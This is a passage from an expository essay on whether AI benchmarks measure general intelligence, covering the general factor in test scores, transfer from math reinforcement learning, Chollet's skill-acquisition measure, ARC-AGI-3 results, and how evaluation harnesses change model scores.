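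Psychologists still disagree about what produces the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the main explanations. One is that a single underlying cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, affects every test.

Tests may also correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes, an idea that goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916. If there are 100 independent processes that matter equally, and each test uses 60 of them at random, two tests will share about 36. That gives a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. Every pair of tests correlates, even though nobody in this example has a general ability.

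A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities strengthen each other as a person develops. A child with a large vocabulary follows math lessons more easily, and the lessons teach her new words. As a result, abilities that began unrelated can end up correlated.

All three explanations fit the same test scores, so correlations alone are not enough to tell them apart, but they have different implications for training. If there is a single cause, practice on one test helps with the others only if it changes that cause. If the tests draw on overlapping processes, practice helps only on tests that use the practiced processes. If mutualism is right, a gain in one ability makes later learning in others easier.

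### The general factor in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The three were not independent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

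A much larger study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a strong general factor. It started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and dropped 85% of them as too similar to others, leaving 591. Across 12 tests, every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences in scores, more than it usually does in people.

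The tests were probably part of the reason, because none covered vision, short-term memory or speed, and some were nearly interchangeable. Models' scores on law, business ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with their scores on health and medicine. Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities under the general factor, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. They also left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a model has absorbed from its training data.

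Later studies also find that one factor dominates. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounts for 75% of the differences in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer gets 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because his method, principal component analysis, also counts some of the variation specific to each test. If five tests all correlated with each other at 0.5, factor analysis would give 50% and his method would give 60%.

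Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialize, but the evidence for this is poor. His analysis also shows the fall from 92% to 64% reported in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, but the first figure comes from eight models and the second from only four. With four models, the main component must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. When he adds models to the sample one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the main component's share on those four benchmarks never drops below 90%.

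The further signs of specialization he finds after removing the general factor from the scores are mostly a result of arithmetic. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, and the average is −0.24. His general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others, which forces the average correlation to be close to −1/4 even if models don't trade one ability for another.

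### How a bigger budget imitates a general ability

Suppose a company builds four models, each with one module for language and one for chess. The modules share nothing and never communicate. The company gives each model a larger budget than the last and spends it on both modules.

| Model | Budget | Language score | Chess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 31 | 22 |
| B | 2 | 41 | 34 |
| C | 3 | 55 | 56 |
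| D | 4 | 73 | 68 |

The two scores correlate at 0.98, so factor analysis would yield an almost perfect general factor. Yet a year of extra language training would not change any model's chess score. Subtracting the budget's effect from both scores leaves remainders with a correlation of exactly zero.

Real models also differ in budget, and some of the correlation among their scores clearly comes from that difference. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlates at 0.54 with the number of parameters. If size affected the tests only through that factor, removing the effect of size would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to roughly 0.67. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, and when Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

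So neither size nor age explains most of the pattern. But both are crude stand-ins for budget, which also covers tuning and the amount and quality of training data. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies optimize them for the same well-known benchmarks. All of this could produce a general factor even if gains in one ability don't improve the others.

A single score can still be useful. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. It applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

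This is a sensible way to follow overall progress when most scores rise together. But the four imaginary models would also climb steadily on such an index, so a rising index is no evidence that gains in one ability reach the others.

### Training a model only on mathematics

Mathematics is the usual subject for transfer experiments because a program can check the answers. The most common training method is reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem several times, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate worked solutions.

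In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that, in most of those that had become good at math, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 math problems with each training method.

Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a 2024 math contest from 13% to 56%. The model's programming score also rose from 30% to 41%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 43% to 58%, although the training covered neither subject. Training the model by imitation instead raised the contest score almost as much, to 52%, and also improved the science score. But it lowered the programming score to 22% and the score for following instructions from 69% to 42%.

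To summarize such results, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain outside math by the average relative gain in math. For reinforcement learning, they report 79.6% on other reasoning tasks, but nearly nine-tenths of the gain outside math comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. In relative terms, that is a gain of 511%, while the 15-point rise in science is a gain of 35%.

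The starting score of 10.7 is suspiciously low. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same untrained model the same planning test and got 54.3. In the earlier experiment, many of the model's answers may have been correct but not in the form the test required. With 54.3 as the starting score, the index would be about 14% instead of 79.6%. There is still some transfer, mainly to science and programming, but much less than reported.

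Cheng and colleagues also ran the experiment on a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. These are some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning on math, in percent:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
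| Using tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions in a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting made-up claims | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Of the 14 tests outside math, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and each got worse on the rest. On eight of the tests, one model improved while the other got worse. Some of the differences are tiny, and Gemma's math barely improved, so there was little gain to carry over to other tests. Even so, nobody could have used Qwen's results to predict Gemma's.

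Repeating the experiment on the same model also gave a different result. Qwen became slightly better at following instructions in Huan and colleagues' experiment and nearly seven points worse in this one, even though the training problems came from the same collection.

Longer training on one ability can deepen the losses in others. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested a model after every 100 steps of reinforcement learning on math. After the first 100 steps, the model had gained 1.74 points in math and lost 0.31 elsewhere. Both the gain and the loss then grew until leveling off after about one pass through the training data.

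Transfer within mathematics seems easier to get. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a small model that learned to produce counterexamples to false mathematical statements and also improved on four standard math benchmarks outside its training. The improvement came from the reinforcement stage, not the earlier imitation stage. This is transfer, but all of it would fall within the mathematics row of the Hendrycks card.

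### Why the same training can help or harm

Training can change how often a model uses a method it already has. Cheng and colleagues sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search. Over 16 attempts at a question, the untrained model used an average of 3.24 different strategies, and the trained model used 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model hadn't used in its 16 attempts at that question. The untrained model might have found some of these strategies with more attempts, so they aren't necessarily new.

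Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model of this change. In its simplest form, training removes the strategies that it didn't reward and keeps the others in their original proportions. The chance of choosing a suitable strategy on a new task is then

P(suitable after training) = P(rewarded and suitable before training) / P(rewarded before training)

Suppose that before math training, a model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts, search on 30%, and rough estimation on 20%. The training rewards only algebra and search, so the model stops estimating and uses the other two in the same ratio as before. Its chance of choosing a suitable strategy rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8) on a new task that only search can solve, but falls from 20% to zero on a task that needs estimation. Both changes occur without the model learning anything new.

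The formula leaves out a lot, including any improvement in how well the model carries out a strategy. But it plausibly explains why Qwen and Gemma responded so differently, since they began with different tendencies. It also resembles Thomson's explanation of human test scores, because in both, transfer depends on what two tasks share.

One way to check whether training has extended the range of problems a model can solve is to allow it many attempts at each one. On the 2024 math contest, training raised Qwen's accuracy on single attempts from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, though, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems at least once and the trained one 83%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. Training had made success more reliable without extending the range of problems the model could solve. On BoxNet, a reasoning task outside the training data, the share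 solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, which is better evidence that a gain reached another ability.

### Transfer among several subjects

Math is only one possible starting point. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems in one of four subjects and then tested each copy on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

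| Trained on | Math | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved math almost as much as training on math. The researchers suspect the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that any practice at reasoning helps the model use it. Logic and puzzles, which were probably rarer in that text, hardly improved without direct practice.

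*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved math and programming nearly as much as training on math did. The math gain therefore probably comes from skills the model already had.

The science column is weak evidence that training improved scientific reasoning. The test offers four choices per question, so guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model scored only 8 to 11%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on math it scored 19.6% and after training on logic 21.5%, both still below guessing. The trained copies may simply have learned to finish with a clear answer, which is a useful but different skill.

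The order of training matters too. A model trained on science and then math dropped from 38.3% to 25.4% in science, roughly the level of guessing. When math came first, the science score reached 40.8%, slightly better than with science training alone. Training on the subjects together usually avoided this loss. A model trained on math, science and logic together scored 95.4% in logic, compared with 88.1% for logic alone. It also improved slightly in science but lost about two points in math.

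*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for mixing subjects. In all six subjects compared, training on a mixture beat training on any single subject. Training on tables raised the score for simulation problems by 14.6 points, while the same amount of math training raised it by only 5.0. Math, the subject developers use most, was among those whose benefits spread least.

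They also measured why some subjects help each other. Each training step changes the model's parameters in a direction that reduces its errors on the current subject. If *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ are the directions of change for subjects A and B, a small step of size *η* on A reduces the error on B by about

*η* (*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. With just two parameters, directions of (3, 1) and (2, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5, so practicing A also helps B. Directions of (3, 1) and (−1, 2) give −3 + 2 = −1, so practicing A does harm. A result of zero means that the subjects don't affect each other.

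Yang, Liu and colleagues used this comparison to choose which subject to practice next. Choosing this way raised the average score by up to 2.8 points over a method that based the choice only on how much the model could currently learn from each subject. The prediction holds only for small steps, so it can guide training, but the model still needs to be tested afterward.

All of these experiments used text. Evidence on pictures is less encouraging, since the models Wen and colleagues tested generally got worse at visual problems after also learning to draw.

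### A before-and-after table for the card

A report card should show how training one ability affects every ability on the card. For the ten abilities on the Hendrycks card, that makes a table of 100 cells. Ten cells show whether training improved the intended ability, and the other 90 show whether it helped or harmed another ability. Published experiments mainly cover mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and language. They provide almost no evidence on whether better memory storage would improve planning or better vision would improve reasoning.

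Each cell should contain the raw scores before and after training, because percentage gains exaggerate any improvement from a low starting point. It should also include a margin of error. The model's math score varied from 36.4% to 41.8% at the first step of the four training runs in *When Domains Interact*, before the model had learned much. A five-point change in a single run may therefore be noise.

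The developer should also train a copy of the model only to give answers in the required format. If that copy improves as much as the one trained on math, the math made no difference. The amount of training and the harness must stay the same, or the effect of a bigger budget could again be mistaken for transfer. Because the results for Qwen and Gemma differed so much, each model needs its own table.

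If a system improves only at what it practices, the finished table will have gains along the diagonal and nowhere else. If a whole row is positive, training that one ability helps all the others, which would be good evidence of generality. A column with similar gains whatever the training, like the math column in the four-subject experiment, more likely shows an ability the model already had and wasn't using.

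This retraining is practical for small models. Each training run in *Where and What to Reward?* took 20 to 27 hours on a graphics processor, so ten abilities with three runs each would take 600 to 810 hours if the other abilities took no longer to train. Only the companies that own the leading commercial models can retrain them, and they would have to publish the losses along with the gains.

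## Whether the system can learn what it was not built to do

In the transfer experiments, researchers chose what a model should learn and gave it thousands of practice problems, whereas a new employee who has to use her office's homemade booking system might get a ten-minute explanation. A card that grades only present skills doesn't record how much practice each skill took, so it would give the same grade to a system that needed ten examples and one that needed ten million. The first is far more likely to cope with a job nobody prepared it for.

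### Buying skill with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance by writing their own knowledge into the program or adding training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores the right move for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, uses the move for the most similar one. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game, but it would still have almost no ability to handle anything new, however much data was added.

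OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat some of the best players in the world. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

People overrate such programs because the same achievement would mean more in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it and could probably learn other things too. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chess program whose programmers worked out the method themselves.

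Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, each task adds this amount to a system's intelligence:

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

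Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice. Chollet measures all three using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. He expresses each relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

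Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long and the system's starting knowledge already supplies 200 of them, so its priors are 0.2. If 400 bits are still missing after combining that starting knowledge with the shortest program that gets every practice problem right, the generalization difficulty is 0.4.

Two systems now take the same lessons and reach full skill, which counts as 1. The fast learner absorbs each point the first time and receives 400 bits of relevant information, so its experience is 0.4. The slow learner needs many points repeated. Chollet counts a repetition as further experience if the learner hadn't absorbed the point before, so suppose the slow learner's experience is 0.8. The fast learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.67 and the slow one 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.40, although both would get the same mark on a final exam. A system that could already do the task would score close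 to zero, because nothing in the test would be new to it.

The full measure averages over many tasks, weighted by importance, so someone has to choose the tasks and the weights. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people and doesn't claim that his definition is the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. That is enough to justify a row for learning on a report card, next to the rows for knowledge and reasoning.

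A more serious objection is that nobody can measure the priors. No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tests that require only the knowledge people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added.

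He also writes that AI systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. Taken literally, this rules out every large language model, since its training text covers far more than a newborn knows. The formula is less strict, because it counts only knowledge relevant to the task. Knowing French history doesn't help solve a puzzle made of colored squares, but having practiced on similar puzzles does, and developers rarely disclose whether a model has.

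### The first two ARC tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to put his argument into practice. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, with one grid in each pair from before a change and one from after. The solver must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new example, getting every square right. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle in the first set and about 300 seconds for one in the second.

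Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practice for by generating unlimited new examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, now thinks developers have found a way to do this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third test, describes the method. A developer has a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers with a program, then trains the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, which cover the possibilities so densely that the real test contains little that is new.

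The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. Part of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. These are the correct ARC codes for those colors, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC data. That doesn't show how much of its score came from practice. The same uncertainty applies to other models with high scores, such as Claude Opus 5, which gets 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

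### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

In a game called s5i5, clicking on certain squares lengthens, shortens or rotates colored mechanisms. A player first has to find out what the controls do (exploration), then work out how the mechanisms affect each other (modeling). She also has to guess what arrangement would complete the level (goal-setting) and find a sequence of moves that produces it (planning). Later levels combine what she learned in earlier ones.

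The scoring rewards players who need few actions. If people typically complete a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system's score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If *h* is 10, a system that takes 10 actions gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. The foundation stops a system at five times the typical human count, so 4% is the lowest score for a completed level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

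A total score can therefore hide different kinds of failure. A system that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. A system that uses as many actions as people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, because those levels are worth 1/15 + 2/15 + 3/15 of the total.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two overlap, but the action count also includes the moves needed to carry out a plan once the player understands the game. If someone takes 80 actions the first time and 50 when she replays the level, she used only about 30 of the original 80 to learn. Reporting both the first-play and replay counts would measure learning more directly.

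The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, because the foundation kept only games that met this standard. Many games had six or more successful players, but up to eight of the ten could have failed. The value of *h* also comes only from people who completed the level. An average person who tried every game would therefore probably score below 100%, and the headline figure doesn't show by how much. It would be clearer to give the percentage of people a system outperforms, as Burnell and colleagues propose for their profiles.

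### Results in 2026

The foundation uses a Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It lets a model carry its own notes from one move to the next but gives it no other help. These are the main results on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models:

| Model | Reasoning effort | When | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | max | at release, March 2026 | 0.50% |
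| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | by July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | July 24 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | September | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | September | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from a revised version of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Opus 4.6 scored only 0.25% under the original rules, which used a stricter human baseline. Both scores are close to zero. If each game has five levels, a system would score 0.50% by completing the first level of about four games at human pace and failing everything else.

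ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, where it scored 30.16%. The fairest comparison is probably with Astra's 54.8% at high effort, although the two companies may mean different things by "high". Astra reached 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. No later model appears to have beaten Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, a figure that EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave in late October.

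### What the rise means

In about six months, the best models went from completing almost nothing to earning well over half the available score on unfamiliar games that came without instructions. Random moves could not have produced this result, because the scoring penalizes wasted actions and ARC Prize rejected levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models tend to succeed or fail completely. Once a model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Astra therefore probably missed most of its 37 points on levels it never completed.

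Some of the rise may still come from training on similar games. The test games are private, but the format has been public since a preview in 2025, so any company can commission games like them. Opus 5 is the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the test came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC score with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC, and its Witness score only tied those of two other models.

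Results on individual games are more informative than the total score. In a Witness puzzle with common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. A person could do that only after playing something similar. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark isn't decisive, and the comparison doesn't cover Astra, but this is the pattern we would expect from Chollet's argument if practice had raised the score. Training on thousands of similar games would increase the priors in Chollet's formula, so the same score would be weaker evidence of intelligence.

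Search could also explain a system's success. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a system can eventually succeed either because it revises its beliefs when the evidence changes or because it keeps exploring. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that, during the 2025 preview, a program that systematically mapped the states of each game did much better than the language models of the time. Few people would call that program a step toward general intelligence. Counting actions penalizes blind search, but not search inside the model, because thinking doesn't count as an action. To distinguish belief revision from continued exploration, a tester could change a rule halfway through a game, as the designer of Turn Bench did, and count how many moves the system takes to notice.

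Because the efficiency measure doesn't count thinking, a system can use few actions and still be expensive to run. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress toward generalization but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. It also says a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and at 62.7% Astra can't yet solve all of them. This caution seems right. The result is good evidence that a model can learn the rules of a small, closed world in one session, which models could hardly do at the beginning of the year. It doesn't show whether the model could learn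 a trade over several months or remember the game the next day.

The rise would barely register on the Hendrycks card. The closest test there is card sorting, which is worth one point out of 100.

### Where new learning is kept

A language model can learn within a session, across sessions or through changes to its weights. People often mix up these kinds of learning, although they differ in how long the result lasts and the resources it takes.

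Within a session, the model learns by using text that is still in its context. When Astra played the game s5i5, it recorded which squares controlled which mechanisms in a shorthand it had made up, and it used these notes to plan later moves. Its weights didn't change, so if the notes disappear when the game ends, so does everything it learned. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses "continual learning" for carrying a lesson from one level to the next, but the term usually means learning that accumulates over a long period without erasing what was learned before. A model could be excellent at carrying lessons between levels and still be incapable of this long-term learning.

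How much a model learns within a session also depends on whether its earlier reasoning stays available to it. Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5% at "low". One possible reason is that a model with no hidden reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the harness carries forward, whereas hidden reasoning is lost after each move, along with any discoveries in it.

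To learn across sessions, a system needs a way to save what it learned and retrieve it later. The simplest method is to store written notes and insert them into later conversations. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Ashpreet Bedi (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that won all 25 public games and wrote manuals for them. A smaller Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42% on the same games using the manuals.

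This is a software vendor's own result, on public games that the foundation refuses to count as evidence of progress toward AGI, but it shows that a written note can carry a skill between sessions and even between models. Gemini didn't discover the rules in the manuals, though, and a manual for one game may be useless in the next. Notes also work better for some things than for others, since a person can easily write down a customer's phone number but would struggle to explain in writing how to recognize that customer's voice.

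Changing the weights is the most thorough of these methods, since the lesson becomes part of the model. Developers do it before release, and some systems also do it while solving a problem. In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights using the few examples in a puzzle before answering it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, reports that this can beat models that rely on what they learned beforehand. The technique reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024. A small model from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training and a large supply of artificial puzzles.

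But if the solver restores its old weights before the next puzzle, none of this learning lasts. If it keeps the new weights, it may lose older skills, because the same weights support many abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In one of the transfer experiments, a model that studied science and then mathematics lost about a third of its science score. A person learning Spanish may mix up a few words of French, but doesn't usually forget how to do long division.

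### GPT-5's zero for storing memories

Burnell and colleagues grade learning and memory separately. A system that masters a game in ten minutes but forgets it by the next morning would score well on learning and badly on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues assess most of both under a single category, long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

Normally, the company fixes a language model's weights before release, so conversations don't change them, and a new session starts without the text of the old one. If a tester tells the model a story on Monday and asks about it in a new session on Wednesday, the model has no access to it. Pasting Monday's conversation into the new session would let the model answer, but it would be rereading the story instead of remembering it.

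A system might earn some of the points with saved notes. A product that stores facts about its users could probably recall a short list, or follow a user's request to write in British English. It would have more trouble with the gist of a movie, the layout of a drawing or a procedure with twenty steps, unless it had saved these in detail before knowing what the tester would ask. The row also includes what Hendrycks and colleagues call personalization adherence, which means applying someone's preferences or corrections consistently without a reminder. This requires the system to recognize when a note is relevant as well as store it.

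A model that scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore get zero in this row. Grading a current product with saved notes would require running the two-day tests on it as people use it.

### What a learning row should report

A single percentage can't describe learning, because how quickly a system learns a skill may not predict how long it retains it. The row should give the amount of practice a new skill needed, how long the skill lasted, what happened to older skills, and whether the system used the new skill unprompted.

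Suppose a tester invents a code for labeling a company's invoices. The first letter stands for a region, the next three digits give the due date as a day of the year, and refunds reverse the digits. Since the code is new, no model can have seen it in training. The tester gives the system one solved example at a time until it decodes 90% of fresh labels correctly, then reports the number of examples. A group of people does the same to provide a human baseline. The tester also needs to record the system's score before the first example, because a system that starts at 60% has probably been trained on something similar and is partly recalling it.

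Two days later, and again after a month, the tester opens a new session and asks the system to decode more labels without repeating the lesson. Untrained people would also forget some of the code, so it is fair to compare the system's scores with theirs after the same delay.

To measure forgetting, the tester repeats earlier tests after the new lesson. If *b* is a score before the lesson and *a* is the score after it, the average loss over *k* older skills is

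F = [(b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂) + … + (bₖ − aₖ)] / k

If scores on three older skills go from 90, 80 and 70 to 88, 80 and 52 after the system learns a new skill, the average loss is (2 + 0 + 18) / 3, or about 6.7 points. This average obscures the large drop in the third skill, so the row should also give the largest loss, 18 points. A hundred lessons may do much more harm than one, so the tester should teach several skills in sequence and retest the first one at the end.

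These invented results show why the measurements belong side by side:

| How the system keeps the lesson | Examples needed | Score after two days | Average loss in older skills | Uses the skill unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only in the conversation | 8 | 5% | 0 points | 0% |
| in saved notes | 8 | 85% | 0 points | 40% |
| in changed weights | 600 | 88% | 7 points | 75% |

A company that needs help for one afternoon could use any of the three methods. For a job that lasts a year and changes every week, saved notes would be easy to update, but the system could easily overlook them. Retraining would need many examples each time and might slowly damage the system's other abilities.

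The last column is the hardest to measure, because asking about the code would give the answer away. The tester has to set a different task that requires it. A week after the lesson, she could give the system a list of payments in which the due dates appear only inside the coded invoice labels, and ask which customers tend to pay late. A person who had learned the code would probably realize that it was useful here. A system that decodes labels perfectly when asked, but replies that the due dates are missing, has stored the skill but can't apply it without being prompted.

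## Whether a grade belongs to the system or to its tools

A model that decodes invoice labels using saved notes depends on software that stores the notes and puts them back into its context. With different software, the same model would get a different grade for memory. Grades for other abilities also depend on the software around the model, and the difference can be large enough to change whether a system counts as a step toward AGI.

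### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the games were the same for both scores, and only the harness differed.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which lets a model keep its own notes but not its hidden reasoning. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Besides preserving the hidden reasoning, it applies compaction when the conversation gets long, replacing the record with a shorter version. These are Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, in percent:

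| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so the differences of a point or two in that column may be due to chance. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens and took just over a quarter of the time.

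Keeping Astra's reasoning after each move seems to explain only part of the gain. In the last row of the table, a model with its effort set to "none" scored 61.5 points higher, though it should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, must account for much of that increase. The published runs turn preserved reasoning and compaction on or off together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

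OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded Sol's earlier reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

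OpenAI argues that it trains its models with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so a test without them measures something nobody uses. The company has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra on its private games.

The Standard harness allows what ARC Prize calls an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers", but it doesn't put models and people under the same conditions. A person remembers why she made her last move without having to write it down. On the other hand, the harness lets a model keep notes, while ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad. A closer human equivalent would be a relay in which a new player takes over after every move, with only the record of the game and the previous player's notes. It would show how many of Astra's missing 37 points people would also lose under those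 conditions.

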